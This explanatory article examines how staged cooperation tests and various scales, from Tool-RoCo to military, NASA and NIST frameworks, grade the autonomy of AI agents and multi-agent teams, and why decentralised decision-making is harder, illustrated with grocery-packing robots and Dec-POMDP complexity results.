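# Measuring AI autonomy with staged cooperation tests, from one orchestrating model to self-organising agents

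## Agents, teams of agents and what a staged test is

Researchers use a staged cooperation test to grade how autonomous artificial intelligence (AI) agents are and how well they cooperate. The agents run on large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots. Researchers give a group of agents the same task several times and change who makes the decisions each time. The stages range from a single model directing everything to separate agents deciding among themselves who joins the work and who does what.

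### How an agent works

The word "agent" is older than language models. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook, counts as an agent anything that we can regard as taking in its surroundings through sensors and affecting them through actuators, such as motors. Russell and Norvig acknowledge that this definition is broad enough to include a pocket calculator, but say that calling a calculator an agent would hardly help anyone understand it.

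Work on language models uses a narrower sense of "agent". *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary code that runs the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Taken together, these definitions describe a language model that repeatedly reads the state of a task, calls a tool and uses the result to choose its next step. A tool call is a structured request by the model to run a named action with stated parameters. The model produces only text, and the harness carries out the requested action.

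For example, suppose a robot called Alice stands at a table and has to pack groceries into a bin. The harness describes the state in text: an apple, a loaf and a tin are on the table, and the bin and Alice's gripper are empty. It also lists the available tools, including PICK and PLACE. The model replies with some reasoning and a tool call, say PICK with the parameter "loaf", which the harness passes to the robot. The loaf is out of Alice's reach, so the action fails, and the harness adds the failure to the record that the model reads on its next turn. The model then calls PICK with "apple", which works, followed by PLACE with "apple" and "bin". The loop continues until the table is clear or the turns run out.

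Tool calls can also fail because the model misspells a tool's name or supplies a word where the tool needs a number, and then the robot does not move. These errors can ruin a group's result before its agents have had to cooperate.

### One job under three arrangements

*Tool-RoCo* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this job for two robots, Alice and Bob. They stand at different sides of a table and together have to pack all the groceries into one bin. The job is small enough to follow through three coordination structures. Each structure sets who decides, who sees what and who may talk to whom in a group of agents.

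In the first arrangement, a single model called the orchestrator divides the work and tells the other agents what to do. It receives the state of the whole table, including each robot's position and tools. The loaf is on Bob's side and the apple is on Alice's, so the orchestrator issues a PICK call for each. It can also make Bob wait while Alice reaches into the bin, so that the two do not collide. In this simple form, Alice and Bob have no models of their own. In other systems, the orchestrator gives written instructions to agents that have their own models and choose their own tool calls, but it still divides the work.

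The second arrangement removes the orchestrator and gives each robot its own model. Alice's model receives only what Alice can perceive, and Bob's only what Bob can. The designer has both robots work from the first turn, and neither model gives the other orders. If the tin stands in the middle of the table, both robots may reach for it, and one call will fail. The model whose call failed then has to work out whether the tin is out of reach or already in the other robot's gripper. With the same groceries, this is much easier if the designer lets the models exchange messages.

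In the third arrangement the group organises itself, which means that the agents decide membership, roles or the division of work while the task runs. Only one robot, picked at random, is active at the start. If it is Alice, Bob stands idle, and Alice's list of tools now includes one that activates Bob. Alice's model packs the apple, then tries to get the loaf and fails. It can keep trying or activate Bob. Once Bob has cleared the far side of the table, Alice's model can use another tool to release Bob. No one has told the model when to activate or release Bob.

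All three runs can end with the same full bin, so you can't tell from the bin alone whether one model planned every movement or two models worked out how to cooperate.

### The staged test and the demand for a grade

A staged test turns this comparison into a measurement by running the same tasks under an ordered series of coordination structures, called settings. The tester changes who decides from one setting to the next, and a model's grade is the last setting it passes. A model that fills the bin as an orchestrator and as a pair of equals, but fails when one robot has to recruit the other, is graded one step below the top. Tool-RoCo, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with rules for scoring them), has four such settings and ranks them as rising levels of autonomy.

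The grade assumes that the arrangements differ only in how much autonomy they require, which is only partly true of the packing job. Between the first arrangement and the second, the right to decide moved from one model to two, but each model also lost sight of part of the table, and two robots could now reach for the same tin. Between the second and the third, the designer added a tool for activating a colleague, but also removed the partner that had been working from the start. A model that fails at a higher setting may lack autonomy, or it may have faced a harder problem with less information. Passing is ambiguous too. Alice's model may have brought Bob in because it judged that the job needed two robots, or because it was trying every tool in its list.

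People still want such a grade, for practical reasons. Agents now work in very large teams. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that reproduced a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. A finished proof is good evidence that the team could do the mathematics, but poor evidence of how the agents divided the work or whether they would manage without the structure their designers gave them. Zhang and colleagues make this complaint about earlier tests of multi-agent cooperation, which typically gave each agent a fixed number of partners and judged cooperation only by the final result.

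The arrangement seems to matter for current models. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents work together efficiently when each can treat the others as tools that take a well-defined request and return a well-defined answer. They struggle when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. A buyer who has seen a model perform well under an orchestrator would therefore be unwise to assume it will do as well among peers.

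Measuring autonomy also has a regulatory use. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose that a third party issue "autonomy certificates" to tell other developers, and other agents, how a given agent behaves. Such a certificate requires a test. *Levels of Autonomy* argues that the usual benchmarks can't serve as that test because they measure how well an agent performs but not how much it does without direction. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, adopts the same argument and calls capability benchmarks alone insufficient.

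### Permission, use and skill

Feng and colleagues' argument depends on treating autonomy as something that a designer sets. A highly capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator can have a great deal if it runs in the background all day and nobody checks its results. They are describing granted autonomy, meaning the decisions that the designer or user leaves to the agent. This differs from exercised autonomy, which is the decisions that the agent actually makes without direction.

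In ordinary use, an agent may exercise less autonomy than it has been granted. Anthropic studied millions of interactions between people and agents, many of them in Claude Code, its programming agent. Users of Claude Code can approve each action by hand or grant the agent more autonomy by letting it proceed without approval, and experienced users do the latter more often. The agent still sometimes stops to ask the user a question when it could have continued, and it does so more often on complex tasks than on simple ones. Anthropic concludes that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product" rather than a fixed property of a model.

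This complicates a test meant to give a model a single grade. In the third arrangement of the packing job, the designer lets Alice's model decide whether to activate Bob. If it never does, its granted autonomy is unchanged, but its record shows no recruitment. The model may have failed to see that it needed help, or every item may have been within Alice's reach and the model may have rightly decided, without direction from anyone, to leave Bob idle. A count of activations would not distinguish the two cases.

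A second distinction is between cooperative skill and ability at the task alone. Cooperative skill is the ability to raise a group's result through what one tells, asks of or does for the others. For example, Alice's model might know there are eggs at the bottom of the bin and warn Bob's before Bob drops a tin on them. Alice would then have improved the result without lifting anything. But if the groceries lie in two separate halves, two competent robots can each clear one side and fill the bin without noticing each other, and a tester who saw only the outcome would wrongly credit them with cooperation. A pair whose models misspell half their tool calls, meanwhile, will fail however sensible their messages are. To detect cooperative skill, a test therefore has to hold individual ability fixed or measure it separately.

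### Independence from whom

Carabelea, Boissier and Florea (2004) noted in *Autonomy in Multi-agent Systems* that most definitions of an agent rely on the word "autonomy", but that researchers had no agreed definition of it. Much of the disagreement becomes manageable once one asks what the agent is supposed to be independent of.

In its most familiar sense, autonomy means independence from a human user. Roboticists have long understood it broadly as the ability to operate for a long period without a human operator. Feng and colleagues build on this idea by defining autonomy as the extent to which designers intend an agent to run without user involvement.

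An agent can also be autonomous from other agents. *Autonomy with regard to an Attribute* (Sanchis, 2007) reviews several older models of autonomy, including one by Castelfranchi and Falcone in which agent X is autonomous from agent Y about goal B. Specifying all three rules out vague claims. Under the orchestrator, Bob has no autonomy from it about anything. In the pair of equals, Bob's model is autonomous from Alice's about which item to pick up. When the group organises itself, Bob's model can't take part until Alice's activates Bob, so on that point the supposedly higher setting gives Bob less independence than the pair of equals. Feng and colleagues don't clearly separate this sense of autonomy from the previous one, because their "user" can be an AI agent, such as an orchestrator that sends requests to other agents.

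Finally, an agent can be more or less independent of its designer's script. Händler (2023) takes this view in *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment*, a classification of multi-agent systems. At the top of Händler's scale, the agents organise themselves, and they are autonomous because they don't depend on rules laid down by the system's architects, whether or not a user intervenes. Russell and Norvig give a related idea in their textbook, that an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own perceptions.

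*LLM-driven design of physics-constrained constitutive models* (2026) gives a clear case of a script. Two agents develop mathematical models of how materials behave: the Creator proposes a model and the Inspector checks it. The designers fixed this order in advance, so the Creator cannot skip an inspection. They had good reason to require inspections, since even a frontier model, Claude Opus 4.7, produced physically invalid proposals about one time in ten when nothing checked it. The Creator has considerable freedom within its turn but little independence from the script. That low independence reflects the designers' judgement about reliability and does not show what the Creator would do if they removed the rule.

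Staged tests mostly vary the last two kinds of independence, from other agents and from the designer's script. In the packing job, a person sets the task and then does not intervene under any arrangement, so the orchestrator is as free of human involvement as the self-organising pair. Replacing the orchestrator with two equal agents changes how far Bob depends on another agent. Letting Alice's model decide whether Bob works at all removes the script's rule that both robots are active from the first turn. Even then, the designer still chooses the list of tools and the number of turns, and sets up the random draw that decides which robot wakes first.

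## Scales of autonomy and what each one counts

From about 2000, long before language models could act as agents, specialists in multi-agent software, military aviation and robotics drew up their own scales of machine autonomy. The scales differ in what they rank highest. One ends with an agent that works alone or gives orders, another with a swarm of aircraft, and a more recent one with an agent whose user can only watch. A staged test also ranks one setting above the rest, so its designer has to decide which kind of autonomy is highest.

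### Freedom from other agents' decisions

In *Autonomy of Decision-Makers in Coalitions*, Barber and Martin define autonomy for agents that work in groups. Their agents were conventional programs, not language models. They count control by any other agent, human or artificial, as a limit on autonomy, because in a large group a human may be far removed from what any one agent does. They also require the agent to be actively pursuing a goal, so a robot switched off in a cupboard has no autonomy, even though it is free from interference.

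No agent is free of all influence, so Barber and Martin distinguish three kinds, which the packing job can illustrate. Bob can change Alice's environment by taking the tin that Alice was reaching for. Bob's model can change the beliefs of Alice's model by reporting that the loaf is out of reach. An orchestrator can decide Alice's next task by ordering Alice to pick up the apple. Barber and Martin treat only this last kind, control over goals and tasks, as the main threat to autonomy. Martin and Barber (2006) explain why in *Adaptive decision-making frameworks for dynamic multi-agent organizational change*. An agent always interprets incoming information for itself, so it keeps some freedom however much others tell it, but it loses part of the decision when it has to accept an assigned task.

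In their final definition, Barber and Martin describe an agent's autonomy with respect to a goal as the degree to which its process of deciding how to pursue that goal is free from intervention by any other agent. They use a thermostat to show why the goal matters. A thermostat keeps a room within a temperature range without anyone's help, but it doesn't choose the range. People who argue over whether it is autonomous are arguing over which goal is more important, keeping the room within the range or choosing the range.

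Informing an agent is harder to distinguish from directing it when the agent is a language model, because both kinds of influence reach the model as text. "The loaf is on your side" is information and "take the loaf" is an order, but a model trained to be helpful may pick up the loaf after either. Barber and Martin suggest classifying each interaction by its primary effect, but concede that this may require knowing the agent's internal design. A tester who has only the messages will sometimes have to guess which effect was primary.

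### Who decides, for which goals, and who must obey

Martin and Barber turn the definition into a notation that a program can use. A decision-making framework consists of three sets, written (D, G, C). D contains the agents that make the decisions, G the goals that they decide about, and C the agents that have committed themselves to carrying the decisions out. An agent's style of decision-making follows from its place in these sets:

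- **Command-driven:** the agent is in C but not in D, so it obeys orders and makes no decisions about the goal.
- **Consensus:** D contains several agents with equal power, and C contains exactly the same agents.
- **Locally autonomous:** the agent is the only member of both D and C, and G contains one of its own goals.
- **Master:** the agent is the only member of D, and C contains at least one other agent.

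Only one framework can apply to a goal at a time, but an agent can take part in several at once, for example by giving orders about one goal and taking orders about another.

Suppose an orchestrator gives every order in the packing job. D then contains the orchestrator, G the goal of filling the bin, and C Alice and Bob. If the designer removes the orchestrator, the result may be two separate frameworks, one in which Alice decides for herself and one in which Bob decides for himself. Both robots have the goal of filling the bin, but in the notation these are two separate goals with the same wording, so either robot can carry on if the other stops answering. Alternatively, the two may agree on a joint plan, which puts both of them in D and both in C. Removing the orchestrator does not by itself determine which arrangement follows, and only the joint plan involves deciding together.

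*Sensible Agents* (Barber, Goel and colleagues, 2000), a short demonstration paper, drew the styles as a "spectrum of autonomy", with command-driven agents at the bottom, consensus in the middle, and both locally autonomous agents and masters at the top. The spectrum is hard to use for grading a group because it places one agent at a time. A master with two followers gives one agent at the top and two at the bottom, with no rule for combining them. An orchestrator is at the top, while Tool-RoCo ranks the setting that has one as the lowest. Agents that share their decisions are only halfway up, below an agent that ignores the others.

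### What happened when agents could switch

Martin and Barber tested the styles in a simulation of naval radar. Three ships each carry a radar, and an agent on each ship sets the radar's frequency. Radars interfere when they are close together and use similar frequencies, so a change that helps one ship can harm another. A fourth ship in the middle, whose radar no agent controls, causes further interference. The three agents have the same abilities and no human takes part, so differences between arrangements can't come from differences in the agents' skill.

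An agent acting alone can choose and adopt a new frequency in one processing phase. A master needs two phases, one to work out everyone's frequencies and one for its followers to receive the orders. Consensus takes at least three. In the first, each agent proposes a complete set of frequencies and shares what it knows about its own radar. In the second, all the agents vote, and in the third they adopt the winning set. Consensus is the slowest method, but it lets agents pool information.

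The first experiment compared five arrangements of the three agents: all acting alone, one master with two followers, all in consensus, and two mixtures in which two agents worked together and the third acted alone. Martin and Barber simulated each arrangement 200 times in each of 72 situations, for 72,000 runs in all, and measured the average interference. The situations covered every combination of two states of communication (working or down), two of position sensing (perfect or absent), two patterns of interference and nine distances between the ships.

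Acting alone was best in 44% of the situations. Consensus was best in 13%, a single master in 4%, and a master with one follower and one independent agent in 13%. In the remaining 26%, no single arrangement was best. With eight agents, acting alone was best in 31% of situations and consensus in 21%.

Independence therefore performed best more often than any other arrangement, though in fewer than half of the situations. This share depends heavily on which situations Martin and Barber included. Communication was down in half of them, and Martin and Barber illustrate how much the situation matters by contrasting acting alone when communication is down with consensus when it is available. A test with reliable radios would probably have ranked the arrangements differently. The arrangements also used different search rules, which may explain some of the difference in results. An agent acting alone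 had an even chance of adopting a frequency that made interference up to 15% worse, in the hope of escaping a dead end, while a master never accepted a worse solution.

In the second experiment, the agents could change their arrangement while they worked. Whenever the situation changed, an agent rated each possible new framework by a simple formula:

desirability = feasibility × (benefit − cost)

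The benefit is the expected improvement in performance. The cost covers the messages needed to make the change and a penalty for breaking an existing commitment. Feasibility is 1 if the agent can communicate with everyone involved and 0 if it can't. The agent then proposes the framework with the highest rating above zero, and the others can accept it, reject it or make a counter-proposal.

Martin and Barber generated 20 scenarios, each a sequence of 27 situations. They compared the switching agents with agents that kept one arrangement throughout, and with agents that changed arrangement at random, to test whether change alone helped. The switching agents had less interference than all the others in all 20 scenarios.

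The agents could look up how each arrangement had performed in each situation in the earlier runs. The experiment is good evidence that switching improves performance when agents know which arrangement suits the situation, but weaker evidence that they can work this out for themselves. Martin and Barber do report that a simple set of rules gave similar results in further experiments. They also warn against applying the rankings to other systems, because a group with a poor method of negotiation would do badly under consensus in any situation.

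The result is still evidence against treating the far end of the spectrum as best. All of these agents could act alone, but they sometimes chose to take orders because the group would do better. An agent that does so gives up control over its frequency and drops to the bottom of the spectrum, even though it has used its autonomy sensibly to choose the arrangement. Self-organisation is this power to change D, G and C during the task, so it has no fixed place on a line from command-driven to locally autonomous. A self-organising group might even appoint an orchestrator, and a tester who gave credit only for the absence of one would penalise the group for a good choice.

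### From remote control to swarms

The US military adopted a scale with groups at the top. *UAV Roadmap 2002* (2002), a Defense Department plan for unmanned aircraft, lists ten Autonomous Control Levels, which engineers developed after a department programme needed a measure of autonomy in 2000:

1. Remotely guided
2. Real-time health and diagnosis
3. Adapt to failures and flight conditions
4. Onboard route replan
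5. Group coordination
6. Group tactical replan
7. Group tactical goals
8. Distributed control
9. Group strategic goals
10. Fully autonomous swarms

*UAS Roadmap 2005* (2005) reports that the directors of the armed services' research laboratories had adopted these levels, which range from remote control of a single aircraft to "self-actualizing group flight". Its chart puts the Predator drone near the bottom and labels the entries for two planned combat aircraft as goals.

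The lowest four levels concern what one aircraft can do for itself, while levels 5 and above concern what several aircraft do together. Judging by their names, an aircraft that plans and flies month-long missions without help, but always flies alone, has no obvious way past level 4, and a pair of less capable aircraft that coordinate their routes would outrank it.

NASA engineers built a shorter scale that also changes what it measures partway through. In *System Analysis Applied to Autonomy*, Young, Yetter and Guynn credit the military levels to the Defense Department and the Air Force Research Laboratory, and report that NASA's programme for long-endurance aircraft found them too numerous and too nuanced for science missions. The programme's own levels run from 0 to 5, and most of them measure how much of a pilot's time the aircraft needs. A remote-controlled aircraft at level 0 needs all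 of it, a semi-autonomous one at level 3 about 20%, and a fully autonomous one at level 4 less than 5%.

Level 5 is collaborative operation by a group of aircraft. Each aircraft need only reach level 3 individually, and together they may take up to 100% of one pilot's time. Five aircraft that each need a fifth of a pilot's attention can therefore count as level 5, above a single aircraft that needs less than a twentieth. Moving from level 4 to level 5 can thus mean more human involvement, both in total and per aircraft. NASA cared about groups because it wanted one operator to manage many aircraft.

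A swarm's place at the top is also doubtful. Bruce Clough, who led work on automated control at the Air Force Research Laboratory, was sceptical of the military's enthusiasm for swarms. *UAV Swarming?* (Clough, 2002) defines a swarm as a collection of autonomous individuals that react to what they sense nearby, and whose interactions produce an overall pattern. A school of fish can form without a plan if each fish heads for the centre of the group, lines up with the others and avoids collisions. Clough thinks that members of a natural swarm don't even know the others exist.

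Clough contrasts a swarm with a team, whose members have different roles, know one another's roles and follow a plan, which lets the team predict where a swarm would only react. A team uses its members efficiently but may fail if it loses one, while a swarm wastes effort but can keep working after losing members. Clough sums up the natural world as "Stupid Things Swarm, Smart Things Team", but saw good uses for swarms, such as searching an area when nobody knows where the target is, or distracting an enemy. Swarms are a poor choice for work that needs specialists or a fixed sequence of steps. Engineers can describe a swarm's behaviour only in probabilities, so they have trouble proving that it will do nothing harmful.

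Clough was criticising a fashion rather than the ten levels, and whoever named level 10 may have meant something closer to a team. But if "swarm" has Clough's meaning, the highest level of autonomy belongs to machines that cannot plan. Nobody gives orders to a member of such a swarm, so by Barber and Martin's definition it is highly autonomous in how it does its task. However, it only follows rules that its designer wrote or produced by simulated evolution, so it has very little independence from its designer.

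### Several axes instead of one line

Huang, Messina and colleagues observed in *Autonomy Measures for Robots* that robotics had no commonly accepted measure of autonomy, and argued that any such measure must cover many dimensions rather than one and serve many audiences. The working group they describe developed the Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS) framework at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which lists Clough among the contributors.

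ALFUS describes a system along three axes. Mission complexity covers the number of subtasks and decisions and how much collaboration the job requires. Environmental difficulty includes terrain, climate and the density of obstacles. Human independence measures how little the system needs from its operators. A robot that crosses an empty car park unsupervised is high on human independence and low on the other two. A robot that crosses a collapsed building under close supervision is high on environmental difficulty and low on human independence.

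A staged test tends to change several things at once, which these axes separate. In ALFUS terms, replacing the packing job's orchestrator with two equal models raises mission complexity and environmental difficulty but does not change human independence.

The axes partly overlap. NIST's sample measures of environmental difficulty include independence from the communication link with the operator, which is also relevant to human independence. Combining the axes into one grade would also bring back the original problem. A robot that scores 8 for mission complexity, 2 for environmental difficulty and 5 for human independence has the same average, 5, as one that scores 2, 8 and 5. A buyer who saw only the average could send the wrong robot into the collapsed building.

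The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Defense Department, went further in July 2012. In *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, it advised the department to stop using levels of autonomy, for two main reasons. Levels focus attention on the computer, but results depend on how the computer and its operators work together. A system can also be at more than one level at once, because people delegate some of its functions and keep control of others. A drone may hold its course without help while its crew studies the pictures and makes every decision about weapons, and this division may change in the next phase of the mission.

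*DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015) summarises the Board's alternative, which defines autonomy as a capability that allows a particular action of a system to be automatic or, within set boundaries, "self-governing". Autonomy here applies to an action instead of a whole machine, much as Barber and Martin apply it to a goal. The Board also replaced levels of autonomy with a framework of three facets, which asks designers to consider who holds which responsibilities at each level of command, how this changes during a mission, and what they give up in exchange for the autonomy they build in.

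War on the Rocks' *Between a Roomba and a Terminator* reaches a similar position by distinguishing three things people mean by "autonomy": the relationship of command between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision the machine takes over. These vary independently. A mine that explodes when someone treads on it is a very simple machine that acts without human approval, while a sophisticated machine can wait for permission at every step.

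An ordered series of settings can still be useful. The objections apply to the claim that the order measures a single quantity called autonomy. A tester could accept all of these objections and still use a series that changes only who makes one particular decision, provided the tester says that this is all it changes.

### The user's role as the measure

Feng, McDonald and Zhang returned to a single line in 2025, but narrowed what it measures. Their five levels for AI agents depend only on the role left to the user:

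1. **Operator:** the user directs the work, and the agent helps when asked.
2. **Collaborator:** the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
3. **Consultant:** the agent leads, and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
4. **Approver:** the agent works alone, and turns to the user when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential.
5. **Observer:** the user can watch the agent and shut it down, but has no other part in the work.

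The designer sets the level separately from the agent's capability, so the same language model could run at any of the five levels if a developer changed the points at which the software stops for the user. This answers some of the earlier objections, since a difficult task or a cluttered environment doesn't move an agent up the scale. It also means the level records how much autonomy the agent is granted, not how often it consults its user.

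The NASA engineers had separated autonomy from capability in a similar way. Young and colleagues define autonomy as the ability to perform tasks without human intervention, and intelligence as how well a machine performs them as the task and surroundings become more complex. Their rough formula for intelligence is mission success multiplied by the complexity of the environment and operation, divided by the number of robots. Adding a second aircraft can therefore raise a system to the top level of autonomy while lowering its intelligence score, unless the addition makes the mission more successful or allows the pair to take on a harder one.

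The Defense Science Board's complaint that a system can operate at several levels at once still applies to Feng and colleagues' scale. A coding agent might edit files freely, ask for approval before deleting anything and leave the choice of what to build entirely to the user. Giving that agent a single number would mean ignoring some of these decisions or averaging over them.

### One system on several scales

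The scales differ in what has to increase for a system to move up, and in how much attention they pay to other agents.

| Scale | What rises | Who assigns the level | Do other agents appear? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum of Barber and colleagues | An agent's control over how it pursues a goal | The designer, or the agents by agreement while they work | Yes, throughout: autonomy is freedom from their decisions |
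| Autonomous Control Levels in *UAV Roadmap 2002* | What one aircraft does for itself, then what a group does together | Military planners and engineers | From level 5 |
| NASA levels in Young and colleagues | Freedom from the pilot's attention, then group operation | Engineers, when they plan a mission | Only at level 5 |
| ALFUS, from NIST | Mission complexity, environmental difficulty and human independence, each separately | Evaluators, from measurements | As part of mission complexity |
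| Feng and colleagues' levels | The agent's freedom from its user's involvement | The designer, possibly with an outside certifier | Only when another agent acts as the user |

In one example, an orchestrator and two robots pack groceries overnight while the owner sleeps. The system as a whole is at or near Feng and colleagues' highest level, since the owner can only look in and switch it off. The orchestrator is a master, at the top of Barber and colleagues' spectrum, and the robots' own models are at the bottom because they take all their orders from it. On the military levels, the robots' coordination would put the group at about level 5.

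Suppose the owner removes the orchestrator, lets the two models decide everything by consensus, and insists on approving each movement. The group is now more egalitarian, and a staged test would probably place it at a higher setting. But its users would call it less autonomous, and Feng and colleagues would agree. Barber and Martin would also agree, because they count a human who controls the decisions as another intervening agent.

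A solitary aircraft that flies for weeks without supervision shows the opposite pattern. Feng and colleagues would put it at level 5, and Barber and Martin would call it locally autonomous, but it reaches only level 4 on both the military and NASA scales because it has no other aircraft to work with.

Like military autonomy scales, Tool-RoCo's four settings place groups that run themselves at the top. No human intervenes in any of the settings, so a model's grade is weak evidence of how much supervision it would need from a user.

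## Why a task gets harder when no one sees the whole

Computer scientists studied groups without a central decision-maker long before anyone built them from language models. Their results give reason to expect lower scores at the higher settings of a staged test, even from agents that reason perfectly. When several agents replace an orchestrator, each usually gets only part of the information the orchestrator had, as in the packing job.

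### Two robots and two bits

A small puzzle shows the effect. Two robots, Alice and Bob, stand at opposite ends of a heavy crate. Each sees one random bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and independent of the other's. If both bits are 1, both robots must lift. Otherwise, both must wait. Any other combination of actions is a failure.

A central decision-maker that sees both bits and commands both robots succeeds every time.

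Suppose instead that each robot decides for itself, sees only its own bit and cannot send messages, although the two can agree on rules beforehand. Their best plan is always to wait, which fails only when both bits are 1 and so succeeds 75% of the time. To do better, they would have to succeed when both bits are 1, so each robot would have to lift whenever it sees a 1. But the pair would then fail whenever the bits differ, because the robot that sees the 1 would lift when it should wait, and they would succeed at most 50% of the time. Choosing between rules at random doesn't help, because the success rate is then an average of the rates for the fixed rules.

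Sending one bit each way brings the pair back to 100%, since both robots then know both bits. With a message in only one direction, the pair stays at 75%. If only Alice reports, Bob knows both bits, but Alice still has to decide what to do when her bit is 1 without knowing Bob's.

The drop of 25 points reflects missing information, not a difference in ability or autonomy. With or without messages, the robots lift equally well, follow the best possible rules and receive no orders. Without messages, they would do just as well if they couldn't see their bits, since "always wait" ignores them.

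### The same world with one decision-maker or several

The standard mathematical model of such problems is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). It extends two older models that have a single decision-maker.

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the world is always in some state. At each step the agent sees the state and chooses an action. It then receives a numerical reward, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent sees an observation instead of the state. The observation may be incomplete or wrong, so the agent has to rely on everything it has observed so far. A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) has several agents, each with its own observations and actions, and a single reward that depends on what they all do.

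Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, define the two-agent version by these parts:

- S, the set of states
- A₁ and A₂, the actions open to each agent
- P(s, a₁, a₂, s′), the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agents take actions a₁ and a₂
- R(s, a₁, a₂, s′), the team's reward for that move
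- Ω₁ and Ω₂, the observations that each agent can receive
- O(s, a₁, a₂, s′, o₁, o₂), the probability that the agents then observe o₁ and o₂
- T, the horizon, which is the number of steps

A local policy δ₁ assigns an action to every sequence of observations agent 1 might make, and δ₂ does the same for agent 2. The aim is to find the pair (δ₁, δ₂) with the highest expected total reward over T steps. In the puzzle, the states are the four pairs of bits, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

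The model has a centralised counterpart, the multiagent POMDP. As Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray (2026) explain in *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control*, the two share the same description of the world and differ only in their policies and histories. A central policy chooses all the actions together, using everything that any agent has observed. An ideal central decision-maker can therefore never do worse than separate agents. It can always copy them by ignoring Bob's observations when it moves Alice, and Alice's when it moves Bob. Separate agents can't always copy the central policy, which gives an ordering of the best achievable results:

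separate observations ≤ pooled observations ≤ full view of the state

In the puzzle these are 75%, 100% and 100%. *A Fundamental Limit in Decentralized Decision-Making* (2026) proves that a gap like this is irreducible for one constrained class of decentralised strategies and also appears as a delay in learning.

Researchers now apply the Dec-POMDP to language models. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (2026) adds to it the length of each model's context window (the text it can read at once) and the maximum length of its replies. Zhang and colleagues also describe each Tool-RoCo task as a Dec-POMDP, but they let the set of active agents change over time.

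### The difficulty of finding the best plan

Computer scientists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with their size. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) classified problems that have one decision-maker, and Bernstein and colleagues added the decentralised case.

| Model | Who decides | What a decision can depend on | Difficulty of finding the best policy |
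|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | One agent | The full state | P-complete |
| POMDP | One agent | Its partial observations so far | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-POMDP | Two or more agents | Each agent's own partial observations so far | NEXP-complete |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. PSPACE contains those that need only a polynomial amount of memory, however long they take. NEXP contains those that a machine could solve in exponential time if it always guessed correctly. A problem is "complete" for a class if it belongs to that class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

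No algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in polynomial time, because P and NEXP are known to differ. Nobody has proved the same of P and PSPACE. If NEXP is also larger than the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as most specialists believe, the hardest Dec-POMDPs take longer than exponential time. These classifications assume a horizon shorter than the number of states, but allowing longer horizons can't make the general problem easier.

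The difficulty jumps because the agents' rules depend on one another. A single decision-maker can summarise its observations as a belief, which is a probability for each state, and work out the best action for each belief separately. Alice can't do this, because the best action after what Alice has seen depends on what Bob would do after each observation Bob might have made. Whether "lift on a 1" is a good rule for Alice depends on Bob's rule. A planner may therefore have to compare whole policies. With two possible observations and two actions, each robot has 128 possible policies for three steps and more than two billion for five.

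Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in an earlier version of the paper, proved the result with a problem in which two agents describe a large square board covered in tiles, with rules about which tiles may be neighbours. Each agent receives one random position and names a tile for it without knowing the other's position. The team incurs a penalty if the positions are the same but the tiles differ, or if the positions are adjacent and the tiles don't fit. The agents are sure to avoid a penalty only if they both answer from the same valid tiling of the whole board. Finding a perfect joint policy is therefore as hard as finding the tiling, and a short description can specify an enormous board.

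The problem remains NEXP-complete even when the agents' observations together reveal the exact state, because no single agent can use all of the information. The earlier version proved the completeness result for three or more agents, and the 2002 paper extended it to two.

### When messages remove the difficulty

Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, added messages to the model, so that at each step the agents observe, communicate and then act. They proved that if sending messages doesn't reduce the team's reward and an agent can send its whole observation, no policy does better than telling teammates everything. This is because agents that hear everything can work out what they would have heard under any other policy, including silence or lying, and act as they would have then.

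When agents share everything they observe, each one knows what a central decision-maker would know. Finding the best plan then becomes PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single agent with a partial view, or P-complete if the pooled observations reveal the state. The puzzle's return from 75% to 100% is an example of this effect.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that messages arrive instantly and without errors, and that the agents remember everything and share one goal. If sending messages can reduce the agents' reward, the general problem is NEXP-complete again. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman give the example of two robots that push a box together and may lose pushing time whenever they communicate.

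Pynadath and Tambe also show that messages make no difference if each agent already sees the full state. Planning is then P-complete for any number of agents, so having several decision-makers does not by itself make the problem hard.

### What this implies for language models

Worst-case results are about finding the best policy for every problem of a given kind, and many individual problems are easy. Al-Husseini and colleagues, for example, ran an exact algorithm on versions of four standard test problems and on a medical evacuation scenario with unreliable communication. Whole classes of problems can be easier too. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2004) shows that the problem becomes NP-complete, a much lower class, when the agents' pooled observations reveal the state, and each agent's observations and effects on the world don't depend on the others'.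 It is P-complete if there is also a single shared goal state and costs are uniform. A packing job with the groceries in two separate halves comes close to meeting these conditions.

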